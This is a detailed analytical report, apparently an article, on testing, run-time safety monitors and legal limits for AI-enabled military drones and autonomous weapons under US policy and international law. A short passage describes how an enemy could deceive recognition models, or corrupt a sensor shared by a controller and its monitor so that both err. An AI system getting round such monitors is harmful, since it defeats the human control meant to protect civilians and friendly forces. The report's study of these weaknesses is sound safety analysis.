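One reply is that general-purpose models are the wrong ones to judge. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told WIRED that the company retrains such models for military work to turn a generalised AI into "a warfighter". Transformer compares this with Waymo, which collected millions of miles of driving data, trained its driverless taxis on them, and tested the cars under human oversight for years. Frontier models would probably need similar training on battlefield data, with tests and safety benchmarks written from scratch. Transformer adds that the companies most willing to do this, such as Anduril, lack the resources of OpenAI or Anthropic.

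The reply is sound for narrow tasks. Small models trained on combat footage recognise targets well in Ukraine, as described earlier. The reply is less convincing for the broad judgement that makes large models attractive. Self-driving cars can learn from a huge amount of ordinary driving, and traffic changes little from day to day. Wars are rarer, and an enemy deliberately changes its vehicles and tactics. Waymo's cars also work only in areas the company has mapped carefully, and Cummings notes that all self-driving systems still need remote human supervision. A drone would need its large model most in unfamiliar territory with no link, where it would have neither a careful map nor remote supervision.

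Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, thinks the United States must experiment with AI in defence to stay competitive, but he told WIRED that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Specialised training may improve a model faster than anyone can prove it has improved.

### Is human error the right comparison?

The other reply is that no weapon is perfect, so a model should only have to do better than what it replaces. Schneider's interview with Horowitz raises the possibility that a robotic weapon might improve on an artillery shell as a Waymo improves on a human driver. A shell cannot tell a tank from a bus, and once fired it lands where it was aimed, even if civilians have since walked into the area. A drone that recognises even some civilians and turns away could do less harm.

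This argument is strong when the alternative really is a shell, weaker when it is a pilot watching live video, and weaker still when it is a drone that returns home after losing its link. Supporters would need to compare error rates for people and machines under the same conditions, and nobody has published that comparison for a large model in combat.

A lower error rate may also fail to reduce the total harm:

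expected mistaken attacks = number of attacks × chance of a mistake in each

Drones that make fewer errors per attack than human pilots can still hit more wrong targets if they are cheap enough to make many more attacks. Pilots who get 2% of 100 attacks wrong hit two wrong targets, while drones that get 1% of 500 attacks wrong hit five. The drones' errors may also come in clusters. Drones running the same model weights have the same blind spots, so all 500 could attack the same kind of ambulance before anyone notices, whereas two tired pilots will usually make different mistakes.

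People make different errors when they work with a model than when they work alone. Horowitz considers generals who trust their dashboards too much a greater danger than killer drones. A commander who has approved 50 sensible plans from a language model and has ten seconds to read the next one could also trust the model too much. Human approval is still a useful safeguard, but tests of it should measure how many bad plans commanders reject when they are tired, hurried and used to the software being right.

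## How is onboard AI tested and kept within limits?

Developers cannot afford enough live tests to show that a learned model almost never fails, so they run most trials in simulation and put a simpler program on the platform to block dangerous commands. This program works well for limits that an engineer can state in numbers, such as a minimum altitude, but not for judging whether a target is lawful. The Pentagon office that oversees weapons tests has lost nearly two-thirds of its civilian posts since May 2025.

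### Why the usual certification does not fit

Certifying ordinary flight software starts with written requirements. For example, an engineer specifies that the autopilot must hold its height to within 30 metres, a programmer writes code to do that, and a tester traces each part of the code back to the requirement. A neural network has no lines of code that correspond to "recognise a tank". The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, notes that such systems derive their logic from training data. Training twice on the same data can produce different models.

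The requirements are often poor as well. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among the main difficulties requirements that are too broad, inconsistent or impossible to test. "Recognise enemy tanks", for example, is too broad because it doesn't specify the distance, weather or camouflage.

A network also gives an answer to any input, even one unlike its training data. An engineer can calculate how a flight-control equation behaves between two tested speeds, but a detector that labels two similar images correctly may still mislabel a third. The Department of Defense manual therefore calls for a separate set of test data that the developers never see, including faulty inputs and examples unlike those used in training.

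The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most image detectors do. The December 2024 version does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the test procedures for them were not mature. It therefore does not cover the reinforcement learning behind Helsing's Centaur or the language models that plan missions in Scout AI's Fury.

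### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

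highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If the system fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and they need about 47,000 trials in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
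| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last row is the standard for airliners. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years to show that by testing alone. Aircraft builders meet the standard by analysing parts they understand, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

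The number of live weapon tests falls far short of even the first row. At roughly $1 million for an AIM-120 missile, 30,000 shots would cost $30 billion. The Air Force has announced two CCA missile shots, one from each type. By the exact equation, which is better than the approximation for so few trials, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's infrared intercepts were successful, the failure rate could still be about 10%.

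The formula also applies only if the trials resemble real use, so 30,000 clean runs over a Nevada desert are weak evidence of how the system will perform over snow. Rare situations need separate trials. If one mission in 1,000 involves an ambulance near the target, 30,000 typical missions will include only about 30 such missions. Even with no failures in those 30, testers could rule out only a failure rate above 10% for that situation.

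### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of test engagements. The thousand simulators in the earlier training example, each running at ten times real speed, could complete 30,000 five-minute engagements in 15 minutes.

The result applies only to the simulated world, however. A simple sum shows how much that can matter:

real failure rate = (share of situations the simulator reproduces × failure rate in them) + (share it misses × failure rate in those)

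Suppose the software fails once in 10,000 simulated missions. If 1% of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, such as ice on a sensor, and the software fails in a tenth of those, the real failure rate is about 1 in 900, eleven times the simulated rate.

A hundred live flights would have only about a 10% chance of revealing this through a failure. But they would have a 63% chance of including at least one flight with an icy sensor, and engineers could then notice that the recording did not match the simulator's prediction. Live flights are therefore more useful for checking the simulator than for counting failures, especially in conditions where engineers trust it least.

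The first AI flights of the X-62A combined the real aircraft with simulated opponents and weapons, a mixture that Pentagon testers call "live, virtual and constructive" testing. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which its programme manager said were to be expected.

Testers also need to use the exact model that will run on board. Under the Department of Defense manual, they should consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for a different computer, since quantisation, a form of compression, can cause errors that don't show up in an average score.

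Loyal wingmen are meant to take part in long-range, networked attacks, but the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has reported gaps in its ability to test such attacks on open-air ranges.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Another approach is to accept that a controller may fail and stop the failure from causing an accident. In run-time assurance, a simple program checks every command and takes over when necessary. It works in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

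1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command. It could be a neural network or a person.
2. A monitor predicts where the aircraft would be, and how fast it would be moving, a moment after obeying.
3. If a backup controller could still recover the aircraft from there, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the backup controller flies the aircraft until it is safe.

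The switching rule has to account for where the aircraft is heading, because an aircraft can be within its limits and already unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. They also describe a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. If it is 31 metres away and closing fast, it is still within the limit but cannot avoid crossing it.

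For an aircraft diving towards flat ground, a simplified rule calculates the height needed to recover:

height needed = v × sin(a) × t + v² × (1 − cos(a)) ÷ (g × (n − 1)) + margin

Here *v* is the speed, *a* the dive angle, *t* the time taken to react and level the wings, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *n* the strength of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. At 200 metres a second in a 45-degree dive, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a 5 g pull-up, the aircraft loses about 212 metres before the pull-up and 299 metres during it. A 100-metre margin brings the total to 611 metres. The monitor would reject any command that took the aircraft below that height in such a dive.

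The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16s since 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The method does not depend on how the primary controller makes decisions, so it worked even though that controller was an unconscious human.

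Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup because each has a narrow job. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses a similar division, with a secondary controller based on the 747's older, simpler control laws. Engineers may not need to verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks made during operation. In their case study, the checks prevented collisions among F-16s flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

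### The safety system on the X-62A

Before the X-62A flights, the Air Force had kept machine learning out of flight control because the risk was high and there was no independent control, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The X-62A provided that control through a safety pilot, who could disconnect the AI, and automatic "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s for testing other experimental controls.

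The Air Current reports that the safety trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the test pilot school, said that for a moment after a trip "things still look like they're going bad", and then they slowly improve. The safety system allowed the school to rate every AI flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the AI was unproven.

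A loyal wingman has nobody aboard to take over, so its backup system has to fly a complete safe manoeuvre and then do something sensible, such as circle or fly home. Engineers have to verify all of this behaviour.

The monitor's calculation is also only as accurate as its model of the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft in the example above is heavier than the software assumes and can pull only 3 g. It needs 809 metres to recover, even without a safety margin, so a monitor that waits until 611 metres acts about 200 metres too late. This is a realistic worry, because a YFQ-42A crashed in April after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Larger margins help, but they also make the backup interrupt more safe manoeuvres. The Pentagon's guidebook calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge.

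### Why a monitor cannot easily check a target

A monitor can only enforce a limit that it can check against reliable measurements, such as height, speed, distance from other aircraft and position on a map. For a weapon, a monitor could also block a launch outside an approved area, after a set time, or without a valid approval code. The backup is also simple, since the weapon stays on the aircraft.

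Whether a target is lawful depends on facts that no instrument measures directly. A truck may carry soldiers or refugees, and the soldiers may be trying to surrender. The attacker also has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the attack. A monitor checking any of this from camera images would need its own recognition model, which would be as hard to verify as the model being checked. A second model trained on different data could catch some mistakes, but both models might fail on the same unusual vehicle.

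Researchers are extending monitors to higher-level decisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors mainly check for problems such as collisions, and proposes one that checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to finish its mission. The vehicle must still be able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. These checks would be useful for a drone as well, but they cover only routes and resources, so a drone could pass all of them while heading for the wrong target.

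Holding fire can also be dangerous. A loyal wingman on patrol usually just misses an opportunity if its launch is blocked, but a ship defending itself against a missile could be lost.

### New conditions and deliberate deception

Some software compares incoming data with the data used in training and raises a warning when they differ too much. A drone could respond by asking a person or by handing control to a simpler program. The software detects obvious changes, such as fog or a failing camera, better than subtle ones, such as a new model of truck that resembles an old one.

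Deliberate deception is harder to test for because a failure rate estimated from trials, such as 1 in 10,000, describes situations that come up by chance, not ones an enemy creates on purpose. Both Pentagon documents therefore recommend adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make the system fail. Making it fail is strong evidence of a weakness, but a team that can't do so may only have had too little time or skill.

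Deception can also affect the monitor. If the monitor shares a sensor with the primary controller, one false reading can cause errors in both. A separate data source reduces that risk but adds some weight and power use.

### How much retesting does an update need?

Crews can load a new model between flights. Strictly speaking, 30,000 trials without a failure are evidence only about the version tested. Repeating those trials for every new version is practical in a simulator but impossible on a test range.

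Run-time assurance reduces verification work because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the primary controller. They still need some confidence in the new controller, because the monitor only keeps the aircraft safe and does not ensure that the new software does its job well. The table applies this reasoning to common changes, as a rough guide rather than official policy.

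| Change | Evidence that still holds | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for an image detector | Flight safety | Recognition, on images the developers have not seen |
| New manoeuvring policy | Flight limits, recognition | Simulated engagements, then some flights |
| Fewer bits per weight | Flight limits | The same situations on the aircraft's own computer, especially rare ones |
| New missile or fuel tank | Recognition | Autopilot and monitor, because the weight has changed |
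| New monitor or backup | Recognition | All the safety tests |

Testers can also run the old and new versions of a model through the same situations and compare their decisions. If the decisions differ in 200 of 30,000 situations, experts can examine those 200 closely. This finds new errors quickly but misses any error that both versions share. The comparison also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the model to do well on a familiar set of situations, which is another reason to keep some test data secret and add to it over time.

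The Department of Defense manual says that testing must keep pace with changes to the model and continue after the system enters service. It tells testers to use risk assessments to decide how much to test. The guidebook suggests certifying a system one task at a time, as instructors do with human pilots. An aircraft might qualify for patrols first and attacks much later. After an update, it could keep flying patrols while testers re-examined its attack software.

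If an enemy repaints its vehicles and the old detector stops recognising them, using a lightly tested replacement may be better than waiting for more tests. This is a reasonable risk on a reconnaissance drone, because its operators can discard a false report, but it is far riskier on a drone that attacks without a person checking the target.

### The September 2026 rules on AI-assisted software

AI now writes some military software, which speeds up updates and adds to the testing. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires the same reviews as for code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted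 software development* that developers remain fully accountable for such code.

People may struggle to keep reviewing and approving software changes when those changes come quickly. The X-62A teams changed so much software over 21 flights that a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 500 hours to get through the changes, and AI can write code far faster than people can.

Reading the code is also a poor way to check a neural network, so the instruction relies on measurement for systems that contain AI. Each armed service or agency has to set performance benchmarks, confirm that the system meets them before deployment, and keep monitoring its performance in use. An aircraft out of contact could record its results for analysis after landing, but a one-way attack drone may leave no recording.

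The instruction does not cover software funded from research and prototype budgets until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. This lets experimental teams try things freely, but a prototype sent to war at short notice could have many tests still to complete.

### A smaller test office

The armed services run most weapons tests themselves. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to check independently whether those tests are realistic and what they show. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work that the law does not require. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work was slowing weapons delivery, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

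The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By January there were nearly four programmes for every post, up from about two before the cuts. Oversight ended for some programmes because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and for others because officials decided they no longer needed it.

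GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff said they had to cover more programmes, or subjects they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. These are the judgements of people whose colleagues had lost their jobs rather than a count of faults, but the staff are best placed to know. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier. According to a critical letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites GAO, DOT&E was covering 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026.

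Outsiders can now see fewer test results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website. According to the letter, the annual reports were gone by 31 July, and the Pentagon had carried out none of 13 recommendations from an earlier GAO report, which criticised the department for not involving testers early enough.

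A separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Automated testing could make up for some of the missing staff, and the September instruction requires DOT&E to accept validated automated results as evidence. But people still have to decide which situations to test and whether a simulator is realistic. DOT&E also wrote the manual that leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, so the smaller office is responsible for working out how to test them.

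## What do the rules require?

Neither US policy nor any treaty bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for designing, testing and approving them, and the law of war governs how people may use them. In November 2026, a United Nations conference agreed to work until 2028 on a possible accord, but did not promise to make it binding.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

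The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials have treated the word as deliberately flexible. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, compares the 2023 text with the 2012 original, whose drafting Scharre led, and finds the phrase unchanged. It has been the centrepiece of the US position in UN talks for years.

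A commander can exercise the required judgment without approving each shot. For example, a commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar in a certain valley for the next hour has made a judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target, even though nobody picks the individual radar.

Some military officers and Pentagon leaders have misread the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy required a human in every decision to fire, and calls this claim wrong. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated the review process as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",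 according to Breaking Defense.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

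Four groups of weapons can skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. They may target objects such as missiles, but not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

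The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels dates from 2023. Scharre notes that it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. The 2012 version assumed that people would be beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the only supervisor may be an operator on a distant ship or shore, and jamming can cut the operator off from the weapon.

Officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining a detector to recognise the same tanks in new paint would probably not require new approval, but training it to recognise trucks as well probably would, because that changes the set of targets.

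The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version required the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together, but Scharre reads the 2023 version as letting any one of them do so. The 2012 version also did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon.

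The review process does not cover early research. In 2023 Breaking Defense gave the CCA and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships as examples of programmes still at that stage. That exemption no longer applies to the CCA, which the Air Force ordered into production in June 2026. A service also cannot avoid the second review by calling an aircraft a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding. But the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the CCA passed a senior review or whether officials classed it as semi-autonomous and exempt.

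### Limits on time, place and failure

A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time, which is a weak restriction on a fast platform:

area within reach = π × (speed × time)²

In ten minutes a wingman flying at 250 metres a second can reach any point within 150 kilometres, an area of about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of the Republic of Ireland. Doubling the time quadruples the area. If the commander also limits attacks to within 10 kilometres of a chosen point, the area falls to 314 square kilometres.

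Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on how long and where it operates. But the directive sets no maximum for either. A submarine could operate autonomously for a month across half an ocean if its commander intended that and the reviewers accepted it.

The duty to test applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through the faster "middle tier" purchasing route, where the Pentagon's test office, now smaller, covers few programmes. Testers must use realistic conditions and an enemy that adapts. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software with new data. After later changes, they must check that critical safety features still work.

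The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no affordable number of trials can guarantee the behaviour of a learned model. The directive's weakness is that it contains no failure rate. Developers are to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the research under secretary is to set minimum standards of risk and reliability. The failure rate chosen largely determines how demanding the rule is, because it sets how many trials a weapon must complete without a failure.

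### What happened to the lost-link rule

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised person had already chosen. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still attack only targets that an operator has selected, and it is exempt from the senior review only if it has no autonomous mode. The Department of Defense also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

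The practical difference depends on what the platform does after losing its link:

- It continues an attack on a bomber that the pilot had already chosen. Both versions allow this.
- It follows a design that lets it start choosing its own targets. Both versions require senior approval, because the 2012 rule was a condition for skipping the review rather than an absolute ban.
- It starts choosing targets because of a fault. The 2012 version told designers specifically to prevent this, while the 2023 version covers it only through the general duty to minimise failures.

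The change is therefore smaller than the deletion suggests, but the old sentence gave testers a concrete check, which was to cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything new. Under the 2023 directive, an approved autonomous weapon may keep attacking without a link as long as it stays within its limits.

### Classifying a wingman, a warship and an interceptor

The same platform can fall into different classes depending on the order it receives. The table applies the 2023 definitions to the three main cases.

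| Platform and task | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Wingman attacks one bomber that a pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Wingman attacks any enemy fighter in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Uncrewed ship fires at a vessel that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Uncrewed ship shoots down missiles aimed at it while an operator supervises | Supervised autonomous | No |
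| Uncrewed ship hunts for any warship of a certain class | Autonomous | Yes |
| Space-based interceptor hits one missile that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Interceptor network fires at any missile rising from an area | Autonomous | Probably |

A weapon with an autonomous mode is subject to the review even if crews rarely use that mode. This matters for Golden Dome because General Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose any level of automation up to full. The Pentagon might argue that the interceptors qualify for the exemption for defending bases against sudden attack, which since 2023 has not required the weapon to be at the base it defends. But the exemption covers "local defense" of installations, and guarding a continent from orbit is hard to describe as local. An operator would also need to be able to stop an engagement that lasts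 only a minute or two.

The exemptions could cover a wingman too. If it shot down a missile heading for the crewed fighter beside it, under a pilot's supervision, it would be defending a crewed platform against a sudden attack. Shooting down the aircraft that launched the missile would be harder to describe as local defence.

The directive does not cover mines or unarmed ships, such as the *Defiant* in its sea trials. The planned Hammerhead mine therefore seems to be exempt, even though it would select and attack targets by itself, perhaps weeks after the submarine Orca laid it.

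### The orders of January and June 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. The order concerned suppliers' conditions on the use of their models and did not change Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. But no US statute bans autonomous weapons, so "lawful" uses can include them. If suppliers can impose fewer limits, restricting these weapons depends more on the Pentagon's internal policy, which it can rewrite by itself.

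President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered such a rewrite within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September, but as of early December there is no confirmed public record of a new directive. The 2023 directive is therefore the best available guide to the rule in force. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the policy may never become public.

NSPM-11 gives some idea of what a new version would contain. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to review the directive every year. It also wants standard methods for testing AI, a test range if Congress funds one, and reliable, controllable systems. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A submarine out of contact for a week can hardly meet that definition, so a new directive would have to explain how the requirement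 applies to systems that are out of contact.

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get the most advanced and reliable AI to troops. There is a good practical argument for speed, since Ukraine's experience shows that an enemy can change its jamming and camouflage within weeks, and a weapon that arrives after a year of review meetings may no longer work. But the directive already allows urgent waivers and exempts most defensive systems. To show that the review is the obstacle, the Pentagon would have to publish how many weapons the review has delayed and for how long.

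Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter a week after the memorandum, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then withdraw permission for bases or overflights, and an enemy could try to bring this about by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. His concern about deception is the most persuasive, because ordinary trials do not measure that risk.

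Others want clearer definitions rather than a faster or slower process. Just Security argues for updating the existing terms instead of replacing them. CSIS would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would bring command software under the rules when it assigns targets to simple drones. It could also cover ordinary radars and planning tools, so the Pentagon would need to say which parts of the chain require review.

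### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress already has some oversight. Under earlier defence acts, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the 2026 defence act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the department uses.

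The bill for 2027 may go further. LawAI finds provisions on autonomous-weapons policy in the committee drafts, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved such provisions in the summer. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Its provisions will bind the Pentagon only if both houses pass the same text and the president signs it. If that happens, they could last, because a defense secretary can replace a directive but not a statute.

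Hegseth also wants a new organisation to run much of this work. On 30 September he proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Each armed service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A memo of 30 November sets targets of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

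Vincent notes that a new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, though the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate. The command would have "service-like authorities", which could let the organisation that fights with a drone also develop and buy it. This could shorten the time between a complaint from the front and a software fix, but it could also weaken the checks, because the commander who wants the weapon quickly would also be responsible for testing it. Directive 3000.09 applies to all commands, but gives most design and testing duties to the armed services, special operations command and defence agencies. A new version of the directive would need to give the new command the same duties.

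### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies regardless of Pentagon policy. Its main rules for attacks are in a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts its three basic duties as binding.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, never on civilians. Soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded are also protected, so an autonomous weapon must do more than recognise a tank.

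Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Programmers can set a fixed limit, such as no attack if the camera detects anyone within 100 metres of the target. They cannot easily program the value of the target, which may change within hours. For example, destroying a bridge may go from important to nearly pointless once an enemy column has crossed it.

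Precautions include checking the target, choosing a method that reduces civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if the facts differ from what was expected. A lost link matters most for this rule because the commander can no longer cancel. If a bus stops beside the target after the drone loses contact, the commander may see it on another camera but cannot stop the attack. Either the drone must detect the bus itself, or the commander must have allowed for that possibility before launch.

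The law places these duties on people, not on software. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon therefore needs good reason to expect that every attack it might make will be lawful. This expectation is much easier to justify for an interceptor aimed at a missile above the atmosphere, or a torpedo in an empty stretch of sea, than for a drone over a city. It becomes harder to justify the longer the weapon operates, because the commander's information goes out of date. The directive's limits on time and area therefore help commanders meet their legal duties as well as reducing accidents.

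### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks new limits on autonomous weapons should be added to existing law. Since 2021 it has proposed banning those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. Under its proposal, the rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. Rules would also limit how long, how widely and how often they could attack, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

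A supervised gun that protects a warship from missiles would satisfy most of these conditions. A submarine that hunts ships while out of contact would fail the supervision condition. A weapon controlled by a large language model might fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, depending on how predictable the treaty required weapons to be.

The proposal is stricter than Directive 3000.09 in two ways. The directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons that target people, although its exemptions cover only weapons that target objects. It also requires supervision only as a condition of some exemptions, not for every autonomous weapon.

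Supporters argue that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is clear and would prevent the worst abuses, such as drones that hunt anyone of a certain age or appearance. Opponents reply that a machine might identify an armed soldier more accurately than a frightened recruit does. Even if machines become that accurate, the question of whether a government could misuse them against its own population would remain.

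### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for weapons that kill without human control. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. More than 100 states favoured a new law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

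The talks ended on 21 November with a weaker result. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

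Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since both countries oppose binding rules and either could have prevented an agreement. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary standards and national reviews of each weapon. China has supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons, including those that nobody can stop once they start. Such a ban could still allow most of the platforms a major power wants.

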